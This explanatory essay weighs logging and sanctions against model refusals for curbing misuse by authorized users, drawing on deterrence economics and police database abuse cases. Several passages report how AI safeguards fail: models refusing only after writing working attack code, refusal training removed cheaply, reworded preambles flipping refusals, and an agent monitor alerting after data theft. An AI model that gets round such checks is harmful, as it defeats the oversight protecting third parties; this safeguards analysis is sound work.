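# Audit after the fact or refusal in advance: preventing misuse of powerful AI models by authorized users

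## What are the two approaches, and who is an authorized user?

Misuse by authorized users is the abuse of a computer system by people who are allowed to log in to it. Organizations try to prevent it in two main ways. One is audit after the fact, which means letting people work freely, recording what they do, and punishing abuse when it is found. The other is refusal in advance, which means building the system so that it declines certain requests or cannot carry them out. Police forces, hospitals, tax agencies and banks have tried both on their own staff, and companies that sell access to powerful AI models now have to choose one or combine them.

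A police analyst might search a police database for an ex-partner's new address. A security researcher vetted by an AI company might ask one of its models to write a working attack on someone else's server. Both would log in with their own passwords, and both have jobs that call for these tools. A password check would stop neither of them, because it only verifies the user's identity.

The analyst's case resembles real ones. In April 2026, Calgary Police Service (2026) announced charges against a civilian employee whom investigators suspect of searching police databases for people with whom she had, or wanted, a personal relationship. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a program for people in the researcher's situation. The program, Daybreak, gives approved security professionals models that refuse fewer requests, and its terms allow them to use these models only on systems that they own,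 operate or have explicit permission to test.

An authorized user is a person with valid credentials and a legitimate role, who may still use the system for a forbidden purpose. An outsider with a stolen password doesn't count. The operator gives the user permission to use the system, but the particular act also needs permission, which often has to come from elsewhere. The analyst needs a case that justifies the search, and the researcher needs the consent of the server's owner, which OpenAI cannot grant. Authorized users who misuse a system have the operator's permission but lack permission for the act.

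### Before, during and after a request

The controls differ mainly in when they act. The earliest is capability restriction, which removes or withholds an ability, a data source or a tool so that no refusal is needed. A police force might leave sealed records out of the analyst's account. An AI developer can remove dangerous material from the data before training a model. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a survey from the time of GPT-4, gives the example of OpenAI removing sexual and violent content from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 3.

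Under pre-approval, a second person must agree before the system runs a request. The US standards agency NIST describes a strict version, *dual authorization*, which requires at least two authorized people to be present and act, each able to spot an incorrect or unauthorized step by the other.

Refusal happens at the moment of the request, when the system declines to carry it out. In an AI product, the refusal can come from the model, trained by its developer to decline, or from a classifier, a separate program that scores requests or answers and flags or blocks those that look dangerous. Most refusals now come from these filters, at least in computer security. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) put 1,290 security requests to each of ten models. For the seven closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service, the provider's filters accounted for 99.5%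 of all refusals, counting cases where a filter handed the request to a different model.

A database lookup takes a second, which leaves almost no time to interrupt the police analyst's misuse. An AI agent, meaning a model that takes many steps on its own, may work for hours on one request, so a monitor can interrupt it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a simulated case in which an agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 may still help an investigator, but it comes too late to prevent the theft.

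Refusals can also come late. Saebo and colleagues found that 863 of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals were immediate, while Claude Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (chunks of text) before refusing. In twelve cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra refused only after leaving behind working attack or demonstration code.

The after-the-fact approach has three steps, each of which depends on the one before. A log is a stored record of who asked a system for what, when, and what it returned. NIST describes an *audit log* as "a chronological record of system activities". An audit is a review of logs after the event to find improper use. A sanction is "a penalty for breaking or not following a rule or law", according to Crouse Health's (2018) policy on *HIPAA*, the US health privacy law. Sanctions range from a warning or loss of access to dismissal or prosecution.

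A New Zealand case involves all three. *Officer convicted and sentenced to community service after unlawfully accessing Police database* (2026), from the Independent Police Conduct Authority, describes an officer whose friend wanted police information about a brother's arrest. An audit confirmed that the officer had searched the police database. The police then got a warrant for the officer's phone and found the friend's request, the officer's replies, and a message asking the friend to delete the exchange.

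The chain breaks if the log is missing or points to the wrong person. Some customers of AI companies have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their requests and answers, so an auditor at the provider has little to read. A log also identifies an account, not a person, so the owner of a borrowed password can be blamed for what the borrower did. Crouse Health treats lending a password as an intentional violation. If the chain holds, it may also produce deterrence, meaning that people avoid misuse because they expect to be caught and penalized. That expectation depends on the detection probability, the chance that somebody notices a given act of misuse and traces it to the person who did it.

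### Most systems mix the two

Few operators pick one end and stay there. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide by an AI security company, sets out five possible responses to a request that might be harmful:

1. allow it;
2. allow it and monitor;
3. allow it after some verification, from a phone number up to a full identity check;
4. refuse it and monitor;
5. refuse it.

Combining refusal with monitoring is the least obvious of these, but a blocked request is evidence that auditors can follow up. Clifford describes providers flagging a user whose requests a filter keeps blocking, then sending a warning, restricting the user's access or banning the account.

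Daybreak has controls both before and after a customer gets access. OpenAI checks identity and intended use before it approves anyone, leaves the reduced refusals off until somebody enables them, keeps some safeguards on even for the most trusted customers, and has terms of use it can enforce afterwards. These layers reflect a limit that OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for businesses, which says the identity and use checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

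### Four kinds of misuse

Which control works depends a good deal on why the person broke the rule. US health privacy rules require hospitals to penalize staff who break privacy policy, so hospitals have had to put these reasons in writing. Columbia University's *Privacy and Information Security Sanction Policy*, which covers its medical center, separates carelessness, failure to follow policy, curiosity, and intent to harm. A slightly different division is more useful for comparing audit with refusal.

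**Honest mistakes.** Somebody faxes a record to the wrong patient or opens the wrong file. Fear of punishment has little to act on here, since the person never decided to break a rule. Columbia responds with training or a warning, and a screen that asks "is this the right patient?" would probably do more. Close by sits the employee who knows the rule and breaks it to get work done. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, convenience was the motive in 60% of breaches by insiders who misused their access. The typical case is a person who emails company data to a personal account in order to work from home. (These figures cover only what the contributing organizations managed to detect and report.)

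**Curiosity.** An Ottawa constable made 69 unauthorized searches of police and vehicle databases in fourteen months, some of them while on sick leave, as CP24 reported in *Ottawa police officer demoted after 69 unauthorized database searches* (2026). Forty-nine were on members of the public, and he could not remember making most of those. He told investigators that he was curious and tended to note the license plates that drove past his house. Three other searches concerned women he had met or seen at the gym, and the remaining 17 had largely to do with his own relationships, so one person's misuse can be of more than one kind. Searches made out of curiosity are worth so little to the person making them that a modest penalty might have deterred him if he had expected it, but he seems not to have. The searches came to light only because he bumped a car while confronting an ex-partner in a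 parking lot, and the car's owner mentioned to the police that he seemed to know her home address. He was demoted for 18 months.

**Personal gain or revenge.** Money was the motive in 33% of the insider breaches that Verizon studied, and a grudge in 4%. These users want something definite, which gives them a reason to plan and to hide what they do. Many take data to a new employer or use it to start a competing business, and an employee who is already leaving has less to fear from dismissal. Audit can still work if it is well targeted. Verizon's analysts recommend reviewing the recent activity of anyone with sensitive access who resigns or loses the job, a simple check that has caught numerous breaches in their data. Columbia recommends termination for this kind of misuse, while users who act out of curiosity may receive only a final warning or a suspension.

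**Determined serious harm.** Some people want to cause damage on a large scale and either accept the punishment or don't expect to live to face it. The hospital policies have no separate category for them, presumably because access to medical records is of little use for killing many people. The category matters for capable AI models. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to change a hospital's backup power system so that it delays switching to emergency power unless the user still has an active account there. The threat of a sanction would do almost nothing to deter somebody willing to do that, but refusing the request, restricting the model's capabilities or interrupting the work might stop them.

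### Who is outside both approaches

Audit and refusal both require an operator who runs the system and holds its records. A person who downloads a model and runs it privately has no operator above them. Nobody keeps a log that an auditor could see, and the provider's filters, which accounted for nearly all refusals in the closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested, stay on the provider's servers.

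The only safeguard left is the developer's training of the model to refuse, which may be weak to begin with. Of the three downloadable models in the same test, GLM 5.3 refused none of the 1,290 requests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five, and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten, all through a filter at the company hosting it. Users can also remove this training. Clifford cites a study that undid it in several of Meta's Llama models for under $200. Leaving a capability out of the model is harder to get around, because the downloaded copy lacks it too, unless the user can train it in.

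The gap comes from private use, but downloadable models are not always used privately. A company that hosts one for its staff is an operator and can keep logs and add filters like any other operator. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, became such an operator in July 2026 while responding to a break-in to its own systems. The leading commercial agents refused to help with critical defensive work, so the company switched to open models that it hosted itself.

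### What each approach has going for it

The police analyst's search would be routine if the ex-partner were a suspect, and the researcher's attack would be a paid service if the server's owner had ordered a test. The difference is the user's purpose, which a system can judge only from what the user types. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions, including a search of cloud storage for files with passwords in their names. The models refused one and complied with the other because the preambles differed, and the preamble is the part of a request that a dishonest user can most easily rewrite. A strict system would also turn away the honest tester, which is a false refusal. An investigator can later ask for the case number or the client's contract, but the log alone may not establish the purpose. In New Zealand, the audit showed what the officer had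 looked up, but the messages on the phone were needed to show why.

But punishing the offender does not undo the harm to the victim. Demoting the constable cannot make anyone's address private again, and as Pramod and colleagues point out, stolen data cannot be recalled. A society may decide to accept this for addresses and rely on punishment to limit the number of violations. The most severe cyberattacks on the scale that Linder and colleagues use may cost lives and are largely irreversible, and defenders often detect them only after severe harm has begun. Even one such attack is too many, however certain the punishment, and only a control that acts before the harm is complete can prevent it.

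## When does the chance of being caught change what people do?

The standard economic answer, set out in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968), assumes that people commit an offense if they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Offenders have the same basic motives as everybody else but face different costs and benefits. This makes the theory a natural place to start with authorized users, most of whom are ordinary employees.

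Becker wrote the expected utility of an offense as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the gain from the offense, in money or in satisfaction, f is the punishment converted to money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is the satisfaction that a given sum brings. For somebody who is neutral about risk, U is just the money itself and the right-hand side shrinks to Y − pf. If the honest alternative is worth zero, the threat deters whenever

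p × f > Y

In words, the chance of punishment times the size of the sanction has to exceed the benefit.

The Ottawa constable made 69 improper searches in fourteen months, although a simple calculation suggests that snooping should be very rare wherever anybody reads the logs. Suppose an employee would pay $200 to look at a neighbor's file, and dismissal would cost that employee $300,000 in lost pay and prospects. If p, the chance of losing the job, exceeds 200/300,000, or about 0.07% (1 in 1,500), that should be enough to deter the employee.

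### Why a small chance often fails

Part of the explanation is that p is smaller than it looks. Nagin, a criminologist who has reviewed this research several times, points out in *Deterrence* that the certainty of punishment is a product of several probabilities: apprehension, then prosecution, then conviction, then an actual sanction. The same is true when auditors review a log. Suppose they review 2% of searches, recognize a fifth of the improper ones they review, and prove half of those cases, and a quarter of the proven cases end in dismissal. The chance of dismissal for one improper search is then 0.05%. The expected penalty is $150, which is less than the $200 the search is worth to the user. A milder sanction requires a higher p to deter the same search. If the likely outcome is a demotion that costs the user $20,000, p has to exceed 1%.

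Repetition also weakens the threat. An employee can lose the job only once, so each further improper search adds only a little to the chance of dismissal. If that chance is exactly at the 0.07% threshold for each search, an employee who makes 69 searches has about a 4.5% chance of being dismissed. About 95 out of 100 such people would never be caught, and would presumably conclude that nobody was checking.

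Users act on their own estimate of the chance of being caught. Tyler (2025) reviews research on how people perceive the risk of punishment and concludes that their estimates often, but not always, affect how frequently they break rules. Employees who have never heard of a colleague losing a job over a search may put the probability near zero, whatever the true figure. People who overestimate the amount of auditing will, at least for a while, behave as if their estimate were correct.

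Delay also weakens the threat, because the look is immediate and the penalty may come a year or more later. If the employee gives a loss that far off only a tenth of its weight, the $300,000 counts as $30,000 and the necessary probability of being caught rises to about 0.7%. I would not rely much on the exact discount, since researchers have studied the speed of punishment much less than its certainty or severity. According to Nagin, this is because speed is hard to measure and its effect is ambiguous even in theory, since a rational person would rather pay a fine later but might want to get a prison term over with.

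The chance of being caught may also matter less when people act on impulse. Becker noted that his approach doesn't assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, but it does require the person to weigh the act in some way. The constable probably didn't do that before each of his 69 searches.

Under this formula, some people will ignore the threat even if they calculate perfectly. An employee who has already resigned might lose only a good reference, worth perhaps $2,000, so a look worth $200 to them would be worthwhile unless the risk exceeded 10%. If a competitor would buy customer data for $500,000, an employee who could lose at most $300,000 would not be deterred even if p were 1. The threat also fails for somebody who expects to die in an attack, because f is close to zero.

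### Certainty matters more than severity

In Becker's formula, a 1% chance of losing $30,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $300,000 have the same expected cost, $300. The two would deter a risk-neutral person equally, but the small chance of the larger loss would deter a cautious person more. Judges, however, have long held that offenders respond more to a change in the probability of punishment than to the same percentage change in its severity. Becker showed that in his model this can be true only if offenders like risk.

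The model also gives whoever runs the system a reason to rely on harsh penalties, since announcing them costs almost nothing and catching people costs money. If offenders are neutral or cautious about risk, and the penalty costs society something to impose, as prison does, the cheapest policy is to push the chance of being caught, p, toward zero and raise the penalty, f, to match. An organization that logs everything, reviews almost nothing and threatens dismissal in its handbook has adopted roughly this policy. One problem, which Becker noted, is that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very severe. A manager may well be just as reluctant to dismiss a good nurse or a scarce engineer.

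Evidence on crime goes against relying on severe punishment instead of a high chance of being caught. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a review for economists, found that studies of police presence consistently detect a deterrent effect, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest one. *Five Things About Deterrence* (NIJ, 2016), a guide for policymakers from the US Justice Department's research arm, draws on Nagin's work and calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. Tyler ranks the speed of punishment below certainty but above severity.

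The later chapter goes through five studies of imprisonment that Nagin considers convincing:

- In California, people with two convictions that counted toward the state's "three strikes" law, and who therefore faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one. The cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the value of the crimes avoided.
- In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for felons who committed gun crimes had no apparent effect on gun homicide.
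- In Florida, offending barely moved at 18, the age at which much harsher adult courts take over.
- In a national survey, young men who reached the age of adult punishment raised their estimate of the risk of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points. They reported no clear change in what they did.
- In a randomized trial on unpaid court fines, the near-certain prospect of even a short stay in jail got people to pay.

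The fines trial, whose result its researchers called "the miracle of the cells", qualifies the finding about certainty. As Nagin remarks, certainty deters people only if it leads to something unpleasant. The consequence doesn't need to be extreme. Introducing a small penalty where there was none can do a lot, while lengthening an already long one does very little.

One explanation for why certainty matters so much is that the official penalty is only part of what an offender stands to lose. An arrest alone can bring the disapproval of friends and family and a loss of standing, however light the sentence. Insiders seem likely to feel this fairly strongly, since they have colleagues, a professional reputation and often a license, and most of the damage is done once their colleagues know.

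Police research needs to be applied to logs with care, though. Nagin distinguishes between police as sentinels, who deter crime by being present where it might happen, and police as apprehension agents, who find the offender afterwards. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from sentinels. In a Minneapolis experiment, doubling patrols at high-crime spots cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Evidence that better detective work deters crime is limited, and it probably doesn't raise the risk of arrest much. An audit is detective work because it looks for misuse after it has happened. An on-screen notice that appears during the search, names the user and states that a reviewer will see the query is closer to a patrol. A hospital has tried something similar in a trial of warning emails.

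A wartime case also suggests that visible policing deters insiders less than it deters other offenders. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery and other street crime rose sharply, but fraud rose less, presumably because police on the street had never done much to prevent it.

### Two experiments on monitoring people at work

The best test of auditing itself comes from village roads in Indonesia. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages that were each about to surface a road with a government grant, typically around $8,800. The people running the projects were authorized to spend the money, and they could steal some of it by billing for more sand and rock than they bought or for workers who had worked for free.

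Normally a village had about a 4% chance of a central government audit. Olken randomly selected areas where officials were told, after the grants were fixed but before building began, that an audit was certain. The auditors then came and read out their findings at an open village meeting. To measure theft independently, engineers dug core samples from the finished roads, surveyed local prices and asked villagers what the workers had earned. The missing money was the difference between the village's accounts and the engineers' estimate of what the road had cost. Olken also built test roads to learn how much material is lost in normal construction.

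Audits of village construction projects cut missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, a fall of about 30%. The estimate is not very precise. Depending on the method, the drop for the roads alone ranged from 4.8 to 8.5 points, and the smallest figure was not distinguishable from zero. But the effect was about the same in villages audited only after construction as in villages that auditors had also visited during it. So the threat of an audit seems to have caused the drop, since auditors who came only after construction were too late to correct anything.

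Almost a fifth of the money still went missing under a 100% audit rate. Olken's explanation is that being certain of an audit is very different from being certain of a penalty. Auditors found some fault in 90% of the villages, but nearly all of it was procedural, such as a missing receipt or an unwritten tender. They rarely had evidence that would support a prosecution. The size of the penalty mattered too. Where the village head faced an election within two years and could lose the job if exposed, the estimates suggest that missing spending fell to about 6%.

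Some of the misuse also moved into hiring, because the auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who got the work. In audited villages, relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, against an average of 30% for all households. Olken thinks this was probably a substitute for stealing, although hiring family could also have been an honest attempt to get a better road. Similarly, auditing one database may push some misuse into another system, or lead a user to phone a colleague with a different login.

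Olken also tried a cheaper way to raise the risk of detection, by sending villagers hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending hardly changed. Theft of wages did fall, by 14 to 22 percentage points, probably because laborers came to defend their own pay. Nobody had the same personal stake in the gravel. People whose records an insider has searched do have such a stake, and could act on it if they were allowed to see who had looked.

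Each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by $468. In a fuller accounting that included longer-lasting roads, the net benefit was about $250 per village. Olken suspected that auditing a quarter or half of the villages would have achieved most of the effect for less money, because the first increases in monitoring tend to matter most.

Nagin and three co-authors published an experiment in 2002 on monitoring at a telephone call center. The employees phoned people to ask for donations, and their pay rose with the number of pledges they reported, so they could earn more by inventing some. The company checked by calling back a sample of the supposed donors, and the researchers varied how much of this checking the employees would notice. A significant share of the employees cheated more when the monitoring seemed to slacken, as Becker's model predicts. A substantial share did not respond to the change.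 Whether employees responded was related to how well they felt the company treated them. Olken cites the study as substantial evidence of diminishing returns to monitoring.

Some employees would behave well without any monitoring, so reviewing their logs only provides evidence that they are honest. Others decide how to behave based on the audit rate. An organization that can't tell the two groups apart has to choose one audit rate for both.

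A later experiment, reported in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, is less encouraging. Researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked their mistakes, but not their punctuality or whether they stole. Monitoring improved the quality of the work only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, so the certainty of being caught wasn't enough on its own. It made the students substantially less punctual under every penalty and did not affect theft, which about 10% of participants committed.

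### When a penalty afterwards cannot be large enough

Everything so far assumes that some available sanction is big enough to deter misuse. Legal scholars have studied what to do when it isn't, in the case of accidents. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) compares lawsuits after the harm with safety rules beforehand. Regulation resembles refusal, while liability resembles audit and sanction because it leaves people free to act and makes them pay later.

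Shavell named four factors that decide between liability after harm and rules set in advance. Two generally favor liability: people usually know their own circumstances better than a regulator does, and administrative costs are lower because a lawsuit costs something only if harm occurs, while a rule has to be applied to everyone. The other two favor rules in advance, because the offender may be unable to pay for the whole harm or may never be sued.

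A person with $300,000 in total assets who does $10 million of damage can pay only 3% of the harm, even if detection is certain. If the victims can identify the culprit only one time in ten, the expected payment falls to $30,000, or 0.3%. To restore the full incentive, a court would have to collect $100 million, which the culprit doesn't have. Prison adds to the penalty, but it is also limited, and Nagin's evidence suggests that the last years of a long sentence add very little deterrence.

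An employee who looks up a neighbor's address usually does less harm than losing the job would do to the employee. The employer can therefore punish severely enough, and the problem is mostly one of detection. But an attack on a hospital's power supply can do more damage than any individual could pay for, and the attacker may plan carefully to leave no trace. Shavell concluded, broadly, that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints.

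A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), showed that regulation, which sets rules in advance, also fails to reduce risk by the right amount when used alone, because the regulator knows too little. In that model, using both liability and regulation is generally best. A system deciding whether to refuse a request has a severe form of the regulator's problem, since an honest tester and an attacker may type the same words.

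### A worked comparison

Suppose users send a system 100,000 requests, 10 of which are misuse. Under audit, the threat of punishment deters 8 of the 10. Under refusal, the system blocks 9 of the 10 but also turns away 1% of legitimate requests. Each false refusal costs the user $100, perhaps an hour or two of work.

Refusal prevents one more misuse than audit does. It also produces about 1,000 false refusals, which cost about $100,000 together. So refusal is the better choice only if one act of misuse does more than about $100,000 of harm. In general the break-even harm is

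H = (legitimate requests × false refusal rate × cost per false refusal) / (misuses blocked − misuses deterred)

Changing one input at a time gives quite different answers.

| Change from the starting case | Refusal wins if one misuse costs more than about |
|---|---|
| None | $100,000 |
| False refusal rate of 0.1% | $10,000 |
| False refusal rate of 5% | $500,000 |
| A false refusal costs $1,000 | $1 million |
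| Audit deters 3 of the 10 | $16,700 |
| Audit deters none | $11,100 |
| Audit deters 9 of the 10 | never |
| Refusal blocks all 10 | $50,000 |
| 100 misuses, with the same rates of success | $10,000 |
| 1 misuse, with the same rates of success | $1 million |

The starting case favors audit. In Indonesia, audits that were certain to happen reduced missing money by about 30%, and at a rate of 3 out of 10 the break-even would fall to $16,700. The starting case also leaves out the cost of reviewing the logs, including time spent on false alarms. If that cost were $40,000, the figure in the first row would drop to $60,000. But the calculation also favors refusal, because it assumes that a blocked user gives up. A user who rewords the request until it passes, or goes to another system, should count as a failure of refusal, and if only one of the nine does so, refusal loses its whole advantage.

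An operator can also add refusal to audit, which is closer to what most operators do. Audit leaves two misuses out of ten. If refusal blocked 90% of those, it would prevent 1.8 more for the same $100,000, and would break even if each misuse cost about $55,600. But the two remaining users were not deterred by the threat of being caught, and they may be harder to stop than the average user. If refusal stopped only one of them, the break-even would return to $100,000.

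The formula uses average harm, which a rare disaster can dominate. If 999 misuses in 1,000 do $1,000 of damage each and one does $1 billion, the average is about $1 million, ten times the break-even in the starting case. An auditor who reviewed a few hundred past cases would probably see only $1,000 misuses and conclude that refusal was not worth the money.

The inputs are also not independent, because the people who want to do the most damage are often the least deterred by punishment. For them, the relevant row is the one where audit deters nobody and the break-even is $11,100. A single serious cyberattack would cause many times that much damage.

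## Did logs stop police officers from misusing databases?

Logs have not stopped police officers from looking up ex-partners, neighbors and celebrities in police databases, and nobody knows how often they do it. Audit should work well here, because almost every search leaves a record tied to a login, officers risk their careers by misusing the data, and departments warn them that somebody may check.

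The Associated Press's *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases* (2016) comes closest to a national count. Its reporters requested records from all 50 states and about three dozen of the largest police departments. They found more than 325 cases from 2013 to 2015 in which police employees were fired, resigned or were suspended after misusing a database. In more than 250 other cases, employees received a reprimand, counseling or something milder, and in over 90 the records mentioned discipline without specifying it.

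The true number of violations was surely higher. Some departments sent no records, and some states refused or said that they didn't track misuse comprehensively. Florida reported about 400 violations of one driver database in two years but left out the punishments. There was also some overcounting. The reporters could not exclude every officer who had only looked up his own name, and California's figures, which gave no names, may count the same person more than once.

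The larger gap is misuse that nobody noticed. Carol Gibbs, a database administrator at the Illinois State Police, told the reporters that when an agency runs 10,000 queries in a month, she can't tell that any was improper unless somebody complains. The FBI's national crime database alone handled about 14 million transactions a day, or about 15 billion over the three years. The tally's roughly 665 penalties, which also cover state systems, come to about one for every 23 million of those transactions. The FBI audited a sample of local departments every three years and did not track how often they misused its data.

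The penalties were often light as well. In Denver, the city's independent monitor found that most of the 25 officers the department punished over ten years received at most a reprimand.

### What Minnesota's auditors flagged

Auditors in Minnesota used the log to look for misuse beyond the cases already caught. *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases* (Office of the Legislative Auditor, February 20, 2013) examined a year of police searches in the state's driver's license database, which holds addresses and photographs. More than 11,000 police users had looked up over 1.4 million people. A month before the report, the state had revealed that an employee of its natural resources department had looked up thousands of people, mostly women. According to the Minnesota Legislative Audit Commission's *Minutes* (2013), the legislative auditor told lawmakers that the database's audit trail had supplied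 the information needed to fire and charge him.

The auditors reported that state investigators had already documented misuse by 88 police employees in fiscal year 2012. But when the auditors checked the log themselves, they found questionable searches by more than half of all users. They counted searches as questionable if a user had looked up people with the same name or surname, or had disproportionately looked up people of one sex.

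A user can meet either test without doing anything wrong. The 11,000 users ran about 3.8 million queries through the state's website that year, or roughly 345 each. If one driver in 500 shares an officer's surname, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of 345 random queries will match it. A match would be almost certain for an officer named Johnson, a common surname in Minnesota. A detective who works on domestic violence may well look up far more people of one sex than the other.

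The auditors' evaluation manager told legislators that the auditors "did not follow up" on the flags and had only wanted a sense of whether the problem went beyond a few people, as MPR News reported in *Auditor* (2013). So at least 0.8% of users, the share with a documented case, misused the database that year, and the flags don't establish how many more did. A narrower test produced a more useful list of 79 "very suspicious" users, who had run more than 500 searches in a month or made at least 70% of their searches for people of one sex. The auditors gave those names to the state agency that runs the database.

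In one of the clearest patterns, 110 employees of 59 agencies searched a murder victim's name 158 times in one month, according to MPR News' *Minnesota audit finds half of cops did questionable searches*. A murder inquiry can involve several agencies but is unlikely to involve 59, so most of those people were probably just curious, though the log doesn't show which ones were investigating. They averaged fewer than one and a half searches each, so a reviewer looking for officers who repeatedly searched the same person would have missed nearly all of them.

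A flag is a reason to ask the officer for an explanation, and someone who knows the officer's shifts and cases has to judge the answer, so the auditors recommended that police chiefs do more of this checking. At least 35 Minnesotans sued over searches of their records, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of many of the cases because hundreds of queries alone did not reveal an unlawful pattern.

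The penalties for proven misuse were also light. *Auditor Says Minn. Police's Data Use Has Problems*, an Associated Press article, reports that the state suspended 28 of the 88 for anything from 15 days to indefinitely and sent 44 a letter, while their own agencies fired two. In the earlier example of a $200 look at a neighbor's file, Minnesota's rate of two dismissals in 88 proven cases would cut the expected penalty from $150 to about $14.

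### Why a valid login limits federal prosecution

Federal charges were rare even before the Supreme Court narrowed the grounds for them in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The defendant, Nathan Van Buren, was a police sergeant in Cumming, Georgia, charged with taking a bribe to look up a woman's license plate. The Associated Press had mentioned his case in 2016.

In an FBI sting, an acquaintance offered Van Buren about $5,000 to find out whether a woman was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and he was sentenced to 18 months in prison.

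The Act covers a person who gets into a computer without authorization or who "exceeds authorized access" by obtaining information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain". Prosecutors argued that an officer is not entitled to obtain a record for a bribe, even if he may obtain it for police work. The justices disagreed, six to three. They held that the provision covers people who get into parts of a system that are closed to them, such as files or databases, but not people who have an improper motive for obtaining information that is open to them. They reasoned that the prosecutors' reading could make it a crime for an employee to send a personal email from a work computer against company policy.

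So an officer who uses a valid login to look up an ex-partner in a database the officer is allowed to access does not commit this federal crime. After the ruling, officers can still be punished under other laws, including state computer-crime laws, bribery law and the federal statute on driver's license data, and they still face ordinary discipline. State penalties vary widely. An Indiana deputy faces over 400 felony charges for allegedly running more than 6,000 improper license plate searches. Idaho's attorney general concluded that a sheriff who searched for his wife's vehicle hundreds of times had committed no crime.

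Restricting officers' access can bring the federal penalty back. If a department closes part of a database to an officer who then gets in anyway, the Act may apply because the officer has bypassed a barrier. The justices left open whether the barrier must be technical or whether a written policy or contract is enough.

### The license plate cases

The newest police databases make misuse more tempting because they hold movements as well as addresses. An automated license plate reader photographs passing cars and stores each plate with the place and time. Flock Safety, the Atlanta company whose cameras were used in most of the recent cases, has installed more than 120,000 of them, which record 20 billion scans a month (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A jealous officer needs to look up an ex-partner's address only once but has a reason to check the location of their car every few hours.

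The largest well-documented case is from Shively, Kentucky, described in KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* (2026). Investigators say a patrol officer ran 2,048 searches between January and May 2026, more than a dozen a day on average, for two vehicles registered to the mother of his child. He allegedly ran 241 of them after she obtained an order of protection against him. He gave a drug investigation as the reason, although she was not the subject of one. A Flock audit tool flagged the searches on a Monday in August, more than three months after they ended, and he was in custody by Tuesday. He faces five counts of official misconduct and five of unlawful access to a computer, and a judge has entered a not-guilty plea for him, according to WDRB's *Judge enters not guilty plea for Shively police officer*.

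If each search had carried even a 1-in-1,000 chance of being noticed, the chance that all 2,048 went unnoticed would have been about 13%. The real chance of a search being noticed was probably lower than 1 in 1,000, at least until somebody ran the audit tool on the log.

The case in Mooresville, North Carolina, was much smaller. The police department audited its Flock searches and found 31 that an officer had allegedly made to track her boyfriend's ex-wife, at least two of them while off duty (ABC News, *Officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife*, 2026). She had listed most of them as motor vehicle infractions. The police arrested her and charged her with accessing computers. The department was also examining ten other possible cases, and the chief thought three of them could be problematic.

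Audits exposed both officers, which was unusual for a long time. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing over these cameras, keeps a list of officers who allegedly used them to track partners, exes or people they wanted to date. In *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026), it reported that internal investigations had first uncovered only a few of the dozens of cases it had reviewed, and that most surfaced after a victim went to the police. The list has since grown to about 90 entries, most of which don't include how the case was discovered. Among those that do, audits uncovered six cases, reporters five, and the people being tracked about five. Four of the six audits date from May 2026 or later.

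These cases, mostly from the institute's list, show the range:

| Place | Alleged searches | What exposed them | How long they ran | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shively, Kentucky | 2,048 | Flock's audit tool | January into May 2026 | Unpaid suspension, ten criminal counts |
| Mooresville, North Carolina | 31 | Department audit | No dates given | Arrest, computer-access charge |
| Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 | Audit | 10 days | Dismissal |
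| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Nearly 180 | Victims checked a public website | Two months | Resignation, misconduct charge |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands | Reporter's inquiry | Several years | Dismissal |
| Revere, Massachusetts | No number given | Ex-girlfriend's complaint | No dates given | Temporary unpaid suspension |

The log was useful in the Milwaukee case even though the department had not caught the officer with it. Some local governments publish records of their Flock searches, and a website called HaveIBeenFlocked lets drivers look up their own plates in those records. The two people in Milwaukee found the officer's searches this way. Reporters in Florida and Indiana spotted other officers through odd patterns in public logs. The two in Milwaukee had a personal reason to check, like Olken's villagers, who were defending their own wages.

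Outsiders may be losing that way of detecting misuse. According to HaveIBeenFlocked, which is critical of the company, Flock told its customers that it was removing officers' names, the plates searched and the free-text reasons from audit logs. The change protects the privacy of drivers and of genuine investigations, but it also leaves police departments with almost all the work of matching searches to people.

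### What Flock has added

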